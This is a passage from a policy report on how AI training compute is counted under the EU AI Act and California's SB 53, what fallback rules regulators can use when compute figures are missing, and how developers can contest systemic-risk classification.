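The formula also ignores the extra computation needed to relate tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text the model reads at once. A footnote in the annex therefore restricts the formula to "large" models, defined as those with many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. This excludes almost no models. Even for an input of a million tokens, a twelfth is about 83,000, and every modern language model has far more parameters than that. The Commission probably meant to refer to the width of the model's internal layers, a much smaller number than its parameter count. As the footnote is written, a developer that trains on very long texts could follow it and still undercount.

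The hardware-based method works for any design, but utilisation is harder to determine. If it is 33% instead of 40%, the estimate for the example model falls just under 10^25. Some of the operations the chips perform recalculate intermediate results, and the annex excludes these from the count. The annex counts all other operations equally, whatever their numerical precision, but many chips perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. A developer that trains in 8-bit on such a chip but bases its calculation on the 16-bit speed would report about half the true total.

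### What a 30% error does near the line

Developers may use any method, provided that in their best judgment the result is accurate within 30% of the figure they report. They must also document their assumptions and uncertainties. For the example model, a reported 1.2 × 10^25 is acceptable if the true total is between 0.84 × 10^25 and 1.56 × 10^25. The model could therefore be below the EU threshold or more than 50% above it. For any reported figure from about 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25, the true total could similarly be on either side of the threshold.

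In these cases the reported figure determines whether the developer must notify. A developer with an honest estimate of 9 × 10^24 need not notify yet, even though the true total might be 1.17 × 10^25. But the margin does not raise the threshold, because the Act's presumption depends on the computation actually used. The European Commission considers a developer's duties to begin when the model crosses the threshold, even if the developer failed to notify. A cautious developer in this range would refine its estimate or notify anyway.

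A 30% margin seems reasonable for an estimate made before training begins. It is harder to justify afterwards, when the developer has its logs and can compare the two methods, but the guidelines do not set a tighter margin then. Under the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, the error makes no difference for the largest models, because a model trained with 10^26 operations is at ten times that level. The error matters more for companies somewhat behind the leaders, and under American laws with a threshold of 10^26, which the largest models may be close to.

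### California's shorter rule

SB 53 gives much less detail on counting. Its total covers the same main items as the EU's, from the original training run to later modifications, but its definitions do not mention synthetic data. If the earlier synthetic data example were ten times larger, the developer would use 7 × 10^25 operations for training and 4 × 10^25 for generating text, a total of 1.1 × 10^26 by the EU's method. In California the developer could argue that only the 7 × 10^25 counts, which is below the state's threshold. The state could reply that the statute lists what the total "includes", and that the list need not be complete.

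California's count includes integer operations, which the EU threshold leaves out. A developer that did part of its training in integer arithmetic might have to count that part in California but not in the EU.

SB 53's definitions also provide no formula, error margin or date for the estimate. A developer could reasonably use the Commission's formulas, but a California court might not accept a figure that was off by 30%.

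### Companies that modify someone else's model

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicator of such a change is the one-third test, which compares the compute used for the modification with the compute used to train the original model.

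The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same additional data takes more computation. Under a fixed threshold, minor changes to large models would count as major ones. The Commission thinks few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and expects the number to grow.

If the company cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the substitute threshold is a third of 10^25 (about 3.3 × 10^24) for an original model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

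Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^24 operations to modify a systemic-risk model that took 6 × 10^25 to train. If the company knows the original figure, its threshold for becoming a provider is 2 × 10^25, and the modification falls far below that. If it doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is 3.3 × 10^24, and the company becomes a provider. The next table adds two other cases.

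| Original model | Line if the figure is known | Line if it is unknown | Whom the substitute favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^25, systemic risk | 2 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Regulator |
| 6 × 10^24, no systemic risk | 2 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | Regulator |
| 4 × 10^24, designated as posing systemic risk | 1.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Modifier |

The substitute usually favours the regulator, because it assumes that the original model only just reached the compute threshold for its category. The third row is an exception, though probably a rare one. It covers a model that the Commission has designated despite training compute below 10^25 FLOP, so the substitute overstates what the original developer used.

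The substitute threshold can be much stricter than the one it replaces, as the second row shows. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, 3.3 × 10^22 operations cost about $23,000, against $1.4 million for the 2 × 10^24 that would otherwise be required. A small company could become a provider after adding less than 1% to the original model's training compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the consultation draft with the final guidelines, shows that the draft used 10^22 as an example of the threshold for general-purpose models. A third of that would have lowered the substitute further, to about $2,300 of compute. The European Commission raised the value after deciding that some of its reference models, which academic and non-profit groups had trained purely for research, did not represent the models the Act should cover.

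A modifier that crosses the threshold takes on duties that depend on the original model. For a model without systemic risk, these are largely limited to the modification itself: documenting the changes, having a copyright policy for the new data and publishing a summary of that data. If the original has systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks.

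A strict substitute gives modifiers a reason to find out the real figure, but they may not be able to. The European Commission's FAQ lists computational resources among the information that the original developer must document for the authorities. The information it must document for companies that build on the model includes the architecture, intended tasks and training data, but not compute. The regulator may therefore be able to obtain the figure that the modifier lacks. It would be fairer for the Commission to check the original developer's file before relying on the substitute.

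The guidelines also leave open how rough an estimate can be before the substitute applies. A modifier might know only that the original model took between 2 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations. That range is far too wide for 30% accuracy, but even its lowest value gives a threshold of 6.7 × 10^24, twice the substitute. The modifier would argue that it can estimate the figure, so the higher threshold applies, and a regulator that wanted to cover it would argue that it can't.

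There is also a gap when the original model took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations. Suppose the original took 9 × 10^24 and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The total, 1.1 × 10^25, is above the systemic-risk threshold, but the addition is less than a third of the original. On the indicator alone, the second company isn't a provider, and the first didn't do the training that crossed the threshold, so neither has systemic-risk duties. The Commission could still argue that the modification changed the model significantly, or designate the model.

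California's definitions contain no equivalent of the one-third rule. If a company lightly fine-tunes a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, it is unclear whether the original run counts towards the company's total. Even a trivial change could make the company a frontier developer if the run counts, but if it doesn't, the company could add 9 × 10^25 operations to the model without becoming one.

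### How outsiders estimate undisclosed compute

Outside researchers can use the same two formulas, but they have to infer some of the inputs because developers disclose little. Erben and colleagues note that, of the companies behind recent reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it allocated compute. Much of their guidance relies on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies.

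Errors in the parameter and token counts multiply. Suppose an outsider estimates that the 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example has 100 to 400 billion parameters and was trained on 5 to 20 trillion tokens. The ends of each range are within a factor of two of the true value, but the resulting compute estimates run from 3 × 10^24 to 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a sixteenfold range that includes the EU threshold.

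Published inputs seem to mislead in one of the annex's examples. To choose its 10^23 threshold, the European Commission estimated the training compute of eight unnamed models with roughly a billion parameters each. For Model H, it took 370,000 chip-hours from the developer's published description, assumed 50% utilisation and arrived at 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The architecture formula would give that result only if the model had trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times the largest amount the annex gives for any other model. If Model H had trained on 36 trillion tokens, like two of the others, utilisation would have been about 16%. Either the Commission assumed much too high a utilisation or the chip-hours included other work. The true figure could easily be a third of the Commission's estimate or less.

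Commentators use Epoch AI's estimates to identify which models have crossed 10^26, but Epoch faces the same difficulty on a larger scale. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, it had identified at least 201 models above the 10^23 threshold and another 126 that were possibly above it, so nearly 40% of the candidates were too uncertain to classify. Such estimates can show that a model is ten times over a threshold, but they are poor evidence that it is 20% over.

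A regulator can estimate training compute more accurately than an outside researcher if it can obtain the developer's records. Erben and colleagues suggest checking whether the two methods agree on a declared figure, since a developer that understated its token count would also have to explain what its chips were doing. To find training runs that a developer has not declared, a regulator would have to rely on sources such as whistleblowers and the monitoring of large computing clusters.

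## What fallback rules exist, and who bears the cost of missing evidence?

A law without a fallback rule tends to favour the developer when evidence is missing, because the regulator usually bears the burden of proof. Legislators in other fields have chosen differently. There are five kinds of fallback rule. The table applies each to the earlier example of a company that ran 150,000 chips for ten weeks, kept no records and used around 10^26 operations.

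| If the figure is missing, the law | Result for the company | Who bears the cost of the gap | What the rule rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as covered | It has the duties unless it proves a total of 10^26 or less | Developer | Keeping records, if the developer is below the line |
| Treats the model as not covered | It has no duties | Public | Not measuring |
| Puts in a substitute value | It has the duties if the law assumes 50% utilisation, but not at 30% | Depends on the value | Measuring, if the true figure suits the developer better than the substitute |
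| Lets the regulator decide on the information available | The regulator weighs chip orders, power bills and witness accounts | Regulator, which must do the work | Cooperation, if silence counts against the developer |
| Forbids the activity until data arrive | It cannot release the model | Developer and its customers | Producing data quickly |

Treating the model as not covered protects innocent companies, but it gives developers a reason to stay ignorant. Wagner (2004) argues in *Commons Ignorance* that American environmental law has this flaw. The statutes do not require companies to assess the harm they might do, and they penalise companies that do assess it with more regulation. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 is a well-known example. Until Congress amended it in 2016, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) generally needed some evidence that a chemical was risky before it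 could order the manufacturer to test it, and without tests it often had none. According to the legal scholar Noah Sachs, academics and government experts came to see the act as flawed and as providing too little protection.

The opposite rule, treating the model as covered, has some support in European case law. In 2025 the EU's General Court accepted similar reasoning when the retailer Zalando could not identify which of its users counted towards a platform threshold. The AI Act's own presumption, by contrast, applies only when training compute is known to exceed 10^25 FLOP.

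A substitute value can favour either side, and the EU's one-third test for modified models favours different sides in different cases. A high enough substitute has the same effect as treating every unmeasured model as covered. Of the five rules, only forbidding the activity keeps the model off the market while it is unclear whether the model is covered.

Some fallback rules apply when the regulator fails to act. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that California's vetoed SB 1047 included a placeholder definition, which would have stayed in force until a state agency adopted new thresholds. Congress used harsher fallbacks, which officials called "hammers", in a 1984 law on hazardous waste. Under that law, landfills would face drastic restrictions unless the EPA wrote alternative rules by a set date.

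### Penalty defaults

The main theoretical argument for a harsh fallback rule comes from contract law. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner coined "penalty default" in their 1989 article *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*. When a contract is silent on some point, the law supplies a term. A penalty default is deliberately a term that at least one party would not want, rather than the one most parties would have chosen. This gives that party a reason to raise the subject and, in doing so, reveal what it knows.

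*Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen, 2006) summarises the English case of Hadley v. Baxendale (1854), in which a miller sued a shipper for the profits he lost when a replacement crankshaft arrived late. The court held that the shipper did not owe those profits unless it had known of the special circumstances. A miller with an unusual amount at stake therefore has to tell the shipper if he wants protection, and the shipper can then take more care or charge more. Under the opposite rule, he could keep quiet and pass the risk to a shipper who knew nothing about it.

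A developer resembles the miller because it knows its own training run and the regulator does not. But a rule that treats unmeasured models as covered gives only developers below the threshold a reason to disclose. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations, and one developer used 4 × 10^25 while another used 3 × 10^26. The first will produce its logs at once, since they free it from the law's duties. The second gains nothing by disclosing, because it is covered either way. The regulator therefore doesn't learn the second developer's figure, although covering that developer may be all the legislature wants.

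For the second developer to disclose the figure as well, the default must be worse for it than the truth. Under the FRONTIER Act's three-tier system, the law could place any developer that refused to state its revenue or spending in the highest tier, with the annual audit and the licensed verifier. Answering would then benefit every developer except those that belonged in that tier anyway.

The parties to a contract can also escape a penalty default by agreeing on another term, but a developer can't negotiate the terms of a statute. Karkkainen therefore defines the regulatory version as a harsh background rule together with an opportunity to win approval for an alternative. Without that opportunity, the rule is just a penalty. For training compute, the law would have to specify what proof is good enough, such as chip logs that an auditor has checked.

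California's Proposition 65, a 1986 ballot measure on toxic chemicals, is Karkkainen's leading example. A business must warn anyone it exposes to a listed chemical unless it can show that the exposure poses no significant risk, which for carcinogens means no more than one extra cancer in 100,000 people exposed for life. The business bears the burden of proof, and a violation can cost up to $2,500 a day. But a state agency may set a numerical limit for a chemical, and a business that stays within it need not warn. Companies therefore have a reason to share data with the agency and help it set limits, although they more often resist such efforts. By 2006 California had set nearly 300 limits.

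This is fairly good evidence that a harsh default can bring out information when there is a clear way to avoid it. The evidence that it reduces pollution is weaker. Karkkainen cites a finding that air emissions of carcinogens fell by 85% in California between 1988 and 1997, compared with 50% nationally. But the finding comes from David Roe, who co-wrote Proposition 65. Other causes, such as federal disclosure rules and ordinary pollution limits, may also explain part of the fall.

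The theory fails where nobody has the information or can get it. Karkkainen points out that a penalty default can induce a company to produce data it does not yet hold, if it is best placed to do so. A developer that lost its logs could reconstruct a rough total from invoices and data-centre records, but a company that modified someone else's model may have no records to work from. Proving that a model is not dangerous is harder still, because tests may be inconclusive. Some laboratories already apply stricter safeguards to their own models when they cannot rule out danger. When nobody can get the evidence, a harsh default burdens careful and careless developers equally and reveals nothing. The argument for it then has to rest on how much harm each of the two possible mistakes would cause.

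### The break-even calculation

Let p be the chance that an uncertain model is dangerous, L the loss if the law misses a dangerous model, and C the cost of covering a harmless one. Leaving the model out has an expected cost of p × L, and covering it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Covering is the better choice when

> p × L > (1 − p) × C

The two sides are equal when

> p = C / (C + L)

Suppose that covering a harmless model costs $5 million and missing a dangerous one would cost $1 billion. The law should then cover a model if the chance that it is dangerous (p) is more than about 0.5%, or one in 200. If the loss from missing a dangerous model (L) were $50 million instead, this break-even chance would be about 9%, or one in eleven. These amounts are only illustrations, and nobody knows L for a frontier model within a factor of ten. Because the break-even chance changes this much when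 L changes by a factor of twenty, the formula can't settle many real disputes. But it shows that people who disagree about a fallback rule may agree about p and disagree about L.

The formula assumes that covering a dangerous model prevents the whole loss, but audits and safety frameworks are unlikely to do that. If these duties prevented a tenth of the loss, the break-even chance would rise to nearly 5% in the first case and to 50% in the second. A harsh fallback rule is therefore hard to defend if the duties it triggers prevent little of the loss.

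A missing compute figure is also not enough to determine p. Suppose a model has an even chance of exceeding 10^26 operations, and that one in fifty models above that line is dangerous and none below it is. Then p, the probability that the model is dangerous, is 1%, which is enough to justify coverage at the higher loss but not at the lower one. The estimate should also depend on why the figure is missing. A developer that withholds logs that could exempt it is more likely to be above the line than one that lost its logs in a data centre fire.

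The formula also omits the option of investigating. Suppose p is 2%, L is $1 billion, and a $200,000 audit would settle whether the model is dangerous. Leaving the model out has an expected cost of $20 million and covering it has an expected cost of $4.9 million, so the audit is far cheaper than either. Nor does the formula account for the effect of the rule itself on how often evidence goes missing. A harsh default might be worthwhile even when p is below the break-even point, if it leads most developers to keep proper records.

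Finally, the calculation adds up costs that fall on different people, since the developer pays C and L falls mostly on strangers. An average also hides the worst cases. A 1% chance of losing $100 billion has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $1 billion, but a legislature could reasonably fear the first more, particularly if the damage were irreversible.

### Banks that do not know what a fund holds

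Banking regulators face a similar problem when a bank buys shares in an investment fund. The capital the bank must hold depends on the risk of the fund's assets, but the bank may not know what those assets are. The Basel Committee's international standard, *Equity investments in funds*, sets out three ways to calculate the capital, each using less information than the one before.

Each asset has a risk weight, a percentage that scales the investment before the capital requirement applies. At the basic requirement of 8%, a $100 investment with a risk weight of 100% needs $8 of capital. The table shows the calculation for a $10 million investment in a debt-free fund whose assets all have a risk weight of 20%.

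| What the bank has | What the standard requires | Risk weight | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, detailed and independently verified reports on the fund's holdings | Weigh each asset as if the bank owned it | 20% | $160,000 |
| A third party's calculation, because the bank lacks the data to do its own | Multiply the result by 1.2 | 24% | $192,000 |
| Only the fund's mandate, which allows it to hold nothing but corporate bonds of any rating | Assume the riskiest portfolio the mandate allows | 150% | $1.2 million |
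| None of these | Apply the fall-back weight | 1,250% | $10 million |

At the last step, the bank must back the whole investment with its own capital, as though it could lose everything. This 1,250% risk weight is also the maximum for funds whose assets the bank can identify, however much those funds have borrowed. A bank must therefore hold more capital if it doesn't identify a fund's assets, unless the fund's true weight is already at the maximum. A rule that merely treats unmeasured AI models as covered gives developers whose models are above the threshold no such incentive to disclose, because their duties are the same either way.

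The Basel Committee's *Capital requirements for banks' equity investments in funds* (2013) explains that the requirements become more conservative at each step to encourage banks to manage their risks better. The Committee published this explanation before the rule was due to apply in January 2017, so it is evidence of the rule's purpose but not of its effect. In the example, just reading the fund's mandate reduces the bank's capital requirement by $8.8 million, so few banks would be likely to skip this step.

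The Committee also hoped that the funds themselves would report more transparently, according to the wiki Open Risk Manual's *BCBS 266*. The penalty falls on the bank, but the bank can press funds to disclose more by refusing to invest in secretive ones. Companies that modify AI models might put similar pressure on developers. If modifying a model of unknown size brought heavier duties, these companies would prefer models whose developers published the training compute. The pressure would be weaker on a developer that gives its model away and does not depend on those companies for revenue.

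### Exporters that do not answer

American anti-dumping law is the clearest example of a regulator making decisions from the information available. Dumping means selling goods abroad at an unfairly low price, typically below the price at home, and the dumping margin is the difference. The Commerce Department sets an extra import duty to offset the margin. To calculate the margin, the department needs the foreign company's price and cost records, which it can't easily seize.

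The U.S. Code's *Determinations on basis of facts available* distinguishes missing evidence from a failure to cooperate. The authorities must use the other facts they have if necessary information is missing for any reason, or if a company withholds information, misses the deadline, obstructs the proceeding or supplies unverifiable figures. They may draw an adverse inference, choosing among the available facts in a way that goes against the company's interests, only if the company has failed to act "to the best of its ability".

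An adverse inference can be severe. The authorities may rely on the petition that started the case, which usually comes from the company's American competitors, and may apply the highest margin from any stage of the proceeding. Since 2015 the statute has expressly not required them to estimate what the margin would have been if the company had cooperated, or to show that the chosen margin reflects the company's commercial reality. They must still corroborate second-hand information where practicable, but they need not corroborate a margin from an earlier stage of the same proceeding. The reason for this severity, according to a summary of trade law on the website of the U.S. Court of International Trade, is that a company should not get a better result by refusing to cooperate than by cooperating fully.

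The two stages lead to different results for the company with 150,000 chips, whose utilisation was probably between 30% and 40%. If it lost its logs by accident and handed over everything else, the regulator might use the midpoint, 35%, and estimate 0.99 × 10^26 operations, just below the threshold. If it refused to answer questions, the regulator could assume 40% and estimate 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. This seems fairer than a single rule for both cases, and it would spare the university group that lost the records of a small experiment.

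The distinction leads to litigation, because "the best of its ability" is an evaluative test. OpenJurist's *Determinations on basis of facts available*, an unofficial database entry, counts 2,066 court decisions that apply this section of the code, the latest from March 2026. The count is a sign of how much there is to dispute, but it is little evidence of whether exporters supply better data than they otherwise would, because companies that answered every question are less likely to have ended up in court over it. An AI regulator would have far fewer cases, but its opponents would include some of the best-funded companies in the world.

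### Chemicals without data

The EU took the strictest approach in its 2006 chemicals regulation, known as REACH. European Union's *Article 5 No data, no market* (2006) bars companies from manufacturing a substance or placing it on the market until they have completed any registration the law requires. The burden of missing evidence therefore falls on the manufacturer, who cannot sell without data. Under the 1976 American act, manufacturers without data could usually carry on.

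Several limits make the ban workable. Under the *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), a company must register a substance once it manufactures or imports at least one tonne of it a year. The information required increases at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. For the more demanding studies at the top two levels, the company submits a testing proposal instead of finished results. Research and development can be exempt from registration for five years if the company notifies the agency, and the work can normally start two weeks after notification.

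REACH gives companies a very strong reason to submit data, because their sales depend on it, but the data may not be good. The regulation lets them replace some tests with computer models or data on similar substances. This spares animals and saves money but leaves room for weak arguments, and the agency first checks whether the submission is complete. The regulation's text doesn't show how much data quality has improved. A similar rule for AI would probably produce compute figures reliably, since they are simple to state and a regulator can compare them with chip records. It would work less well for safety reports, which could be complete but uninformative.

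Such a rule would also need to define which activities it forbids. REACH covers manufacture as well as sale, so a company cannot avoid it by keeping a chemical for its own use. If an AI law banned only the release of unmeasured models, a developer could still use one internally. Banning training without a prior estimate would also cover models kept for internal use, and developers already make estimates to plan their budgets. But a mistaken ban at that stage could leave thousands of expensive chips idle.

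The EPA's default factors are a milder response to missing data. When the agency sets a safe daily dose for a chemical, it often has only animal studies. By default, it takes a dose that caused no observed harm in animals and divides it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than animals, then by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. If important studies are missing, it may divide by up to another 10. If 50 milligrams caused no observed harm in animals, the limit for people would be 0.5 milligrams, or 0.05 with the full extra factor.

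Better data can replace these factors. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 requires an additional tenfold margin to protect infants and children from pesticide residues in food, and the EPA may use a different margin only if reliable data show that it would be safe for them. A manufacturer therefore has a reason to pay for a study if it expects to show that its product is safer than the default assumes, and a reason to avoid one if it suspects the product is more harmful, unless the agency can order the study anyway. Default factors are therefore likely to encourage mostly favorable studies, and a regulator that relied on voluntary studies would see too many reassuring results.

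A compute threshold could use a factor in the same way. If the regulator's best estimate is 6 × 10^25 operations and the true figure could plausibly be twice as high, the law could require the regulator to use 1.2 × 10^26 until the developer supplies better evidence. The factor would have to be public and fixed in advance so that the developer could predict whether the law would cover it.

### The objection from small firms

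Harsh defaults tend to be hardest on small companies. Keeping logs, hiring an auditor and paying lawyers cost roughly the same whatever the size of the business, and a large developer has staff for all of it. A $5 million cost is minor for a company that spends a billion dollars a year on research, but it could close a start-up. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar criticism of Proposition 65, arguing that it imposes significant costs on many businesses, including legal fees and settlements. A business that did nothing wrong may still settle if that is cheaper than proving its innocence.

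Proposition 65 exempts businesses with fewer than ten employees. That is simple, but it works poorly for AI, where a small team with rented chips can train a large model. An exemption based on computing capacity would fit better. The sample clause from earlier in this report, which would have caught the university group, could read:

> If a developer had access to enough computing capacity to exceed 10^26 FLOP and cannot produce a reliable figure, the model counts as exceeding 10^26 FLOP unless the developer proves otherwise.

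The regulator would now have to prove capacity before the presumption applied, which it could often do from data-centre records. A group with 100 A100 chips could perform at most about 8 × 10^22 operations in a month, less than a thousandth of the threshold, so a single invoice for its chips would be enough to show that the presumption did not apply. The wording would still need to specify the period over which capacity is counted, since even a small cluster could reach the threshold given enough time.

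Sharing the work also reduces the burden. REACH requires companies that register the same substance to submit much of the data jointly, through a lead company, but a company can submit separately if joining would be disproportionately expensive or would reveal valuable secrets. Basel lets a bank without enough data use a third party's calculation, but with a 20% higher risk weight. A small AI company could similarly rely on its cloud provider's record of the chips it rented, with a modest upward adjustment.

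These replies answer most of the objection on training compute, because a small developer can prove cheaply that it was far below the threshold. They do not answer it for companies that modify large models, which need records that someone else holds. They are weakest where the developer has to prove that something is safe. Karkkainen notes that the risk assessments needed to clear a business under Proposition 65 are often beyond the scientific abilities of an ordinary polluting facility. A start-up that had to show its model could not help with a cyberattack would be in much the same position, while a larger rival could buy the expertise.

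## How can a developer contest its classification?

A developer whose model passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations may argue that the model should not carry the AI Act's extra duties for systemic risk. It must make the argument in its notice to the European Commission, and it bears the burden of proof. The duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission does not appear to have ruled on any such argument yet, so the best guide is litigation over the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the Digital Services Act (DSA), two other EU laws that put duties on companies that exceed fixed thresholds. The EU's General Court has upheld the thresholds and the heavy burden of proof, although its main rulings may not be final. In the United States, a federal court struck down a designation that rested on several criteria weighed together.

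### The presumption and the notice

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's official online copy, places a model in the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, proven or presumed, or if the Commission individually decides that it belongs there. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

A developer that expects to cross the threshold usually has to give notice before the main training run. It files the notice through the online platform EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. If the developer doesn't give notice, the Commission can still designate the model and can fine the developer for failing to notify.

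Because of how Article 51 is worded, the developer of a capable model that used little compute can have safety duties without having to tell anyone. Suppose a developer matches the best models in the world with 8 × 10^24 operations. The model enters the class at once because it has high-impact capabilities, and its developer has the safety duties without any decision by the European Commission. But according to a footnote in the Commission's detailed guidelines, only two events require a notice: crossing 10^25 operations, and modifying a systemic-risk model heavily enough to pass the one-third test. The Commission could close this gap by adding benchmarks to the Act's test. Until it does, it has to find such models itself and designate them.

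### What the developer has to show

The European Commission's *Article 52* allows a developer to present, with its notice, "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer can argue either that the model lacks high-impact capabilities or that it has them but poses no systemic risk.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that concedes its model has high-impact capabilities has few grounds left for contesting the classification. It cannot rely on safeguards, whether built or planned, such as filters that block questions about pathogens, because the Commission considers that the model still poses risks that someone must keep assessing and reducing. The developer might argue that the model will have very few users, but the Act's definition of systemic risk also covers foreseeable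 harm to public safety, which a few users could be enough to cause.

Most developers would therefore base their case on the model's capabilities. In its guidelines, the Commission asks for benchmark results. If the model does not exist yet, it asks for forecasts of those results, for example from scaling analyses, which predict a large model's performance from that of smaller ones. The Commission also "strongly" advises developers to describe anything else that affects what the model can do, such as its architecture, the number of training examples, the methods used to select data, the tools it will use and the length of text it can handle.

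The Commission compares the developer's model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so the standard changes as those models improve. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A developer might plan a training run of 1.5 × 10^25 operations when the leading models have used 3 × 10^26. If it forecasts lower scores than theirs on every major benchmark, it seems to have a good case. If it expects its model to match them at finding software flaws but trail them everywhere else, the outcome is much harder to predict. Neither the Act nor the guidelines settle whether a model must match the leading models overall or only in one dangerous field.

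The early deadline weakens the developer's evidence, because a developer that notifies before training has to argue from forecasts, which are less reliable for particular abilities. The comparison date also puts the developer at a disadvantage. A model that the developer expects to match January's leading models may be well behind the leading models by the time it goes on sale in September, but the Commission will have compared it with January's.

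Under the guidelines, the Commission also intends to ask whether the arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. The word "manifestly" is not in Article 52. It comes from the DMA, which legislators adopted two years before the AI Act. A developer could object that they left the word out of the AI Act on purpose. The Commission could reply that Article 52 requires the developer to "demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk, which is at least as demanding. The guidelines might help some developers, since it may be easier to cast clear doubt on a presumption than to prove that a model poses no systemic risk. For now, EU judgments on the DMA are the closest thing to an interpretation of the AI Act's test.

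### What applies while the decision is pending

A developer must comply with the systemic-risk rules while the Commission considers its arguments against classification. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end only when it informs the developer. If it rejects them, the developer is subject to the rules from the moment the model met the condition.

Article 52 of the AI Act sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, whereas the DMA gives it 45 working days. The DMA and the DSA also give companies more time to comply after a designation than the AI Act does, with six months under the DMA and four months under the DSA.

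Early notice partly makes up for this. Suppose a developer notifies the Commission two weeks before a 100-day run that will use 2 × 10^25 operations at a steady rate. The model crosses 10^25 on day 50, so the Commission has about nine weeks to decide before the presumption based on actual compute applies. If it decides in that time, the developer may never have to comply. If it takes six months, the developer must comply for about the last four.

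Before rejecting a developer's arguments, the Commission must send the developer a draft of its decision and let it respond. The developer can also see the file, except for other companies' secrets, and the Commission must give reasons for its final decision. The developer can then ask the General Court to annul the decision, normally within about two months, and can appeal that court's ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law.

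Even after the Commission accepts a developer's arguments, the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially or if the information it gave proves incomplete or wrong. The Commission may then reverse its decision. Suppose a developer wins an exception with a forecast that its model will score 40% on a test of hacking ability, and the finished model scores 70%. The developer would probably have to report the result. The Commission can also later designate the same model on other grounds.

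### Designation below the line

When the Commission designates a model below 10^25 operations, it has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmark results, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and its access to tools
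- reach in the EU market, which the annex presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access
- the number of registered end users

The annex does not weight these criteria. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an "overall assessment", and a Commission Q&A adds that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive". Even a developer that can predict fairly well whether it will have 10,000 business users cannot predict how much that will matter next to a mediocre benchmark score.

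Annex XIII also lets the Commission designate a model when compute records are missing. The Commission can use a training run's cost or energy use as evidence of the compute, and it does not need to prove a figure above 10^25 because it can also rely on the other criteria. In the earlier example of the company with 150,000 chips and no logs, electricity bills and good test scores might be enough for designation. Designation is therefore a fallback rule in practice, but it depends on the Commission noticing the model. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the 60-member scientific panel has held its first meeting and that the Commission has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

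The three ways into the class differ in when the duties begin and in what the developer can do afterwards.

| How the model enters the class | When the duties begin | Reassessment under Article 52 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer notifies, and the Commission rejects its arguments | When the model met the condition | None |
| The developer fails to notify, and the Commission designates the model | When the model met the condition | None |
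| The Commission designates the model under Annex XIII | When the Commission informs the developer | After six months, for new reasons |

Only a developer designated under Annex XIII has a right to ask for reassessment. It must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the developer must wait another six months to ask again.

This arrangement is hard to justify for models above the threshold. High-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models, so a model that had them in 2025 may be ordinary in 2027. A model below the threshold can leave the class on that ground, but for a model above it, the Act provides for arguments only "with its notification". The Commission could presumably reconsider the case if the developer asked, but Article 52 does not oblige it to. The developer of an ageing model may have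 to either wait for the Commission to raise the threshold or withdraw the model.

### No rebuttal or designation on record

The Commission has not announced that it has accepted or rejected a developer's arguments, or that it has designated a model under Annex XIII. An online claim that it designated three models in May 2026 has no Commission source and is best disregarded. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets, so a real designation should normally appear there.

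The first known enforcement steps concerned matters other than classification. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes formal requests for information that the Commission's AI Office sent on 29 August 2026. One set covered safety, security and outside evaluations, and its recipients reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

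The lack of disputes may mean that developers above the 10^25 threshold accept their classification. The largest ones could hardly deny that their models are among the most advanced. A company somewhat above the threshold whose models trail the leaders is more likely to bring a challenge, but it may prefer to wait and see whether the Commission raises the threshold. There may also be unpublished decisions.

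### ByteDance and the Digital Markets Act

The DMA imposes competition rules on "gatekeepers", companies that run platforms on which other businesses depend to reach customers. Its procedure closely resembles the AI Act's. A company that meets the numerical thresholds must notify the Commission, which presumes it to be a gatekeeper. With its notice, the company may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that it is "exceptionally" not one. The corresponding sentence in the AI Act has mostly the same wording.

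ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, notified the Commission in July 2023 and contested the presumption. The Commission found the company's arguments too weak to manifestly call the presumption into question and designated it that September (*Judgment of the General Court in Case T 1077 23*, 2024). ByteDance sued in the General Court of the European Union and lost in July 2024.

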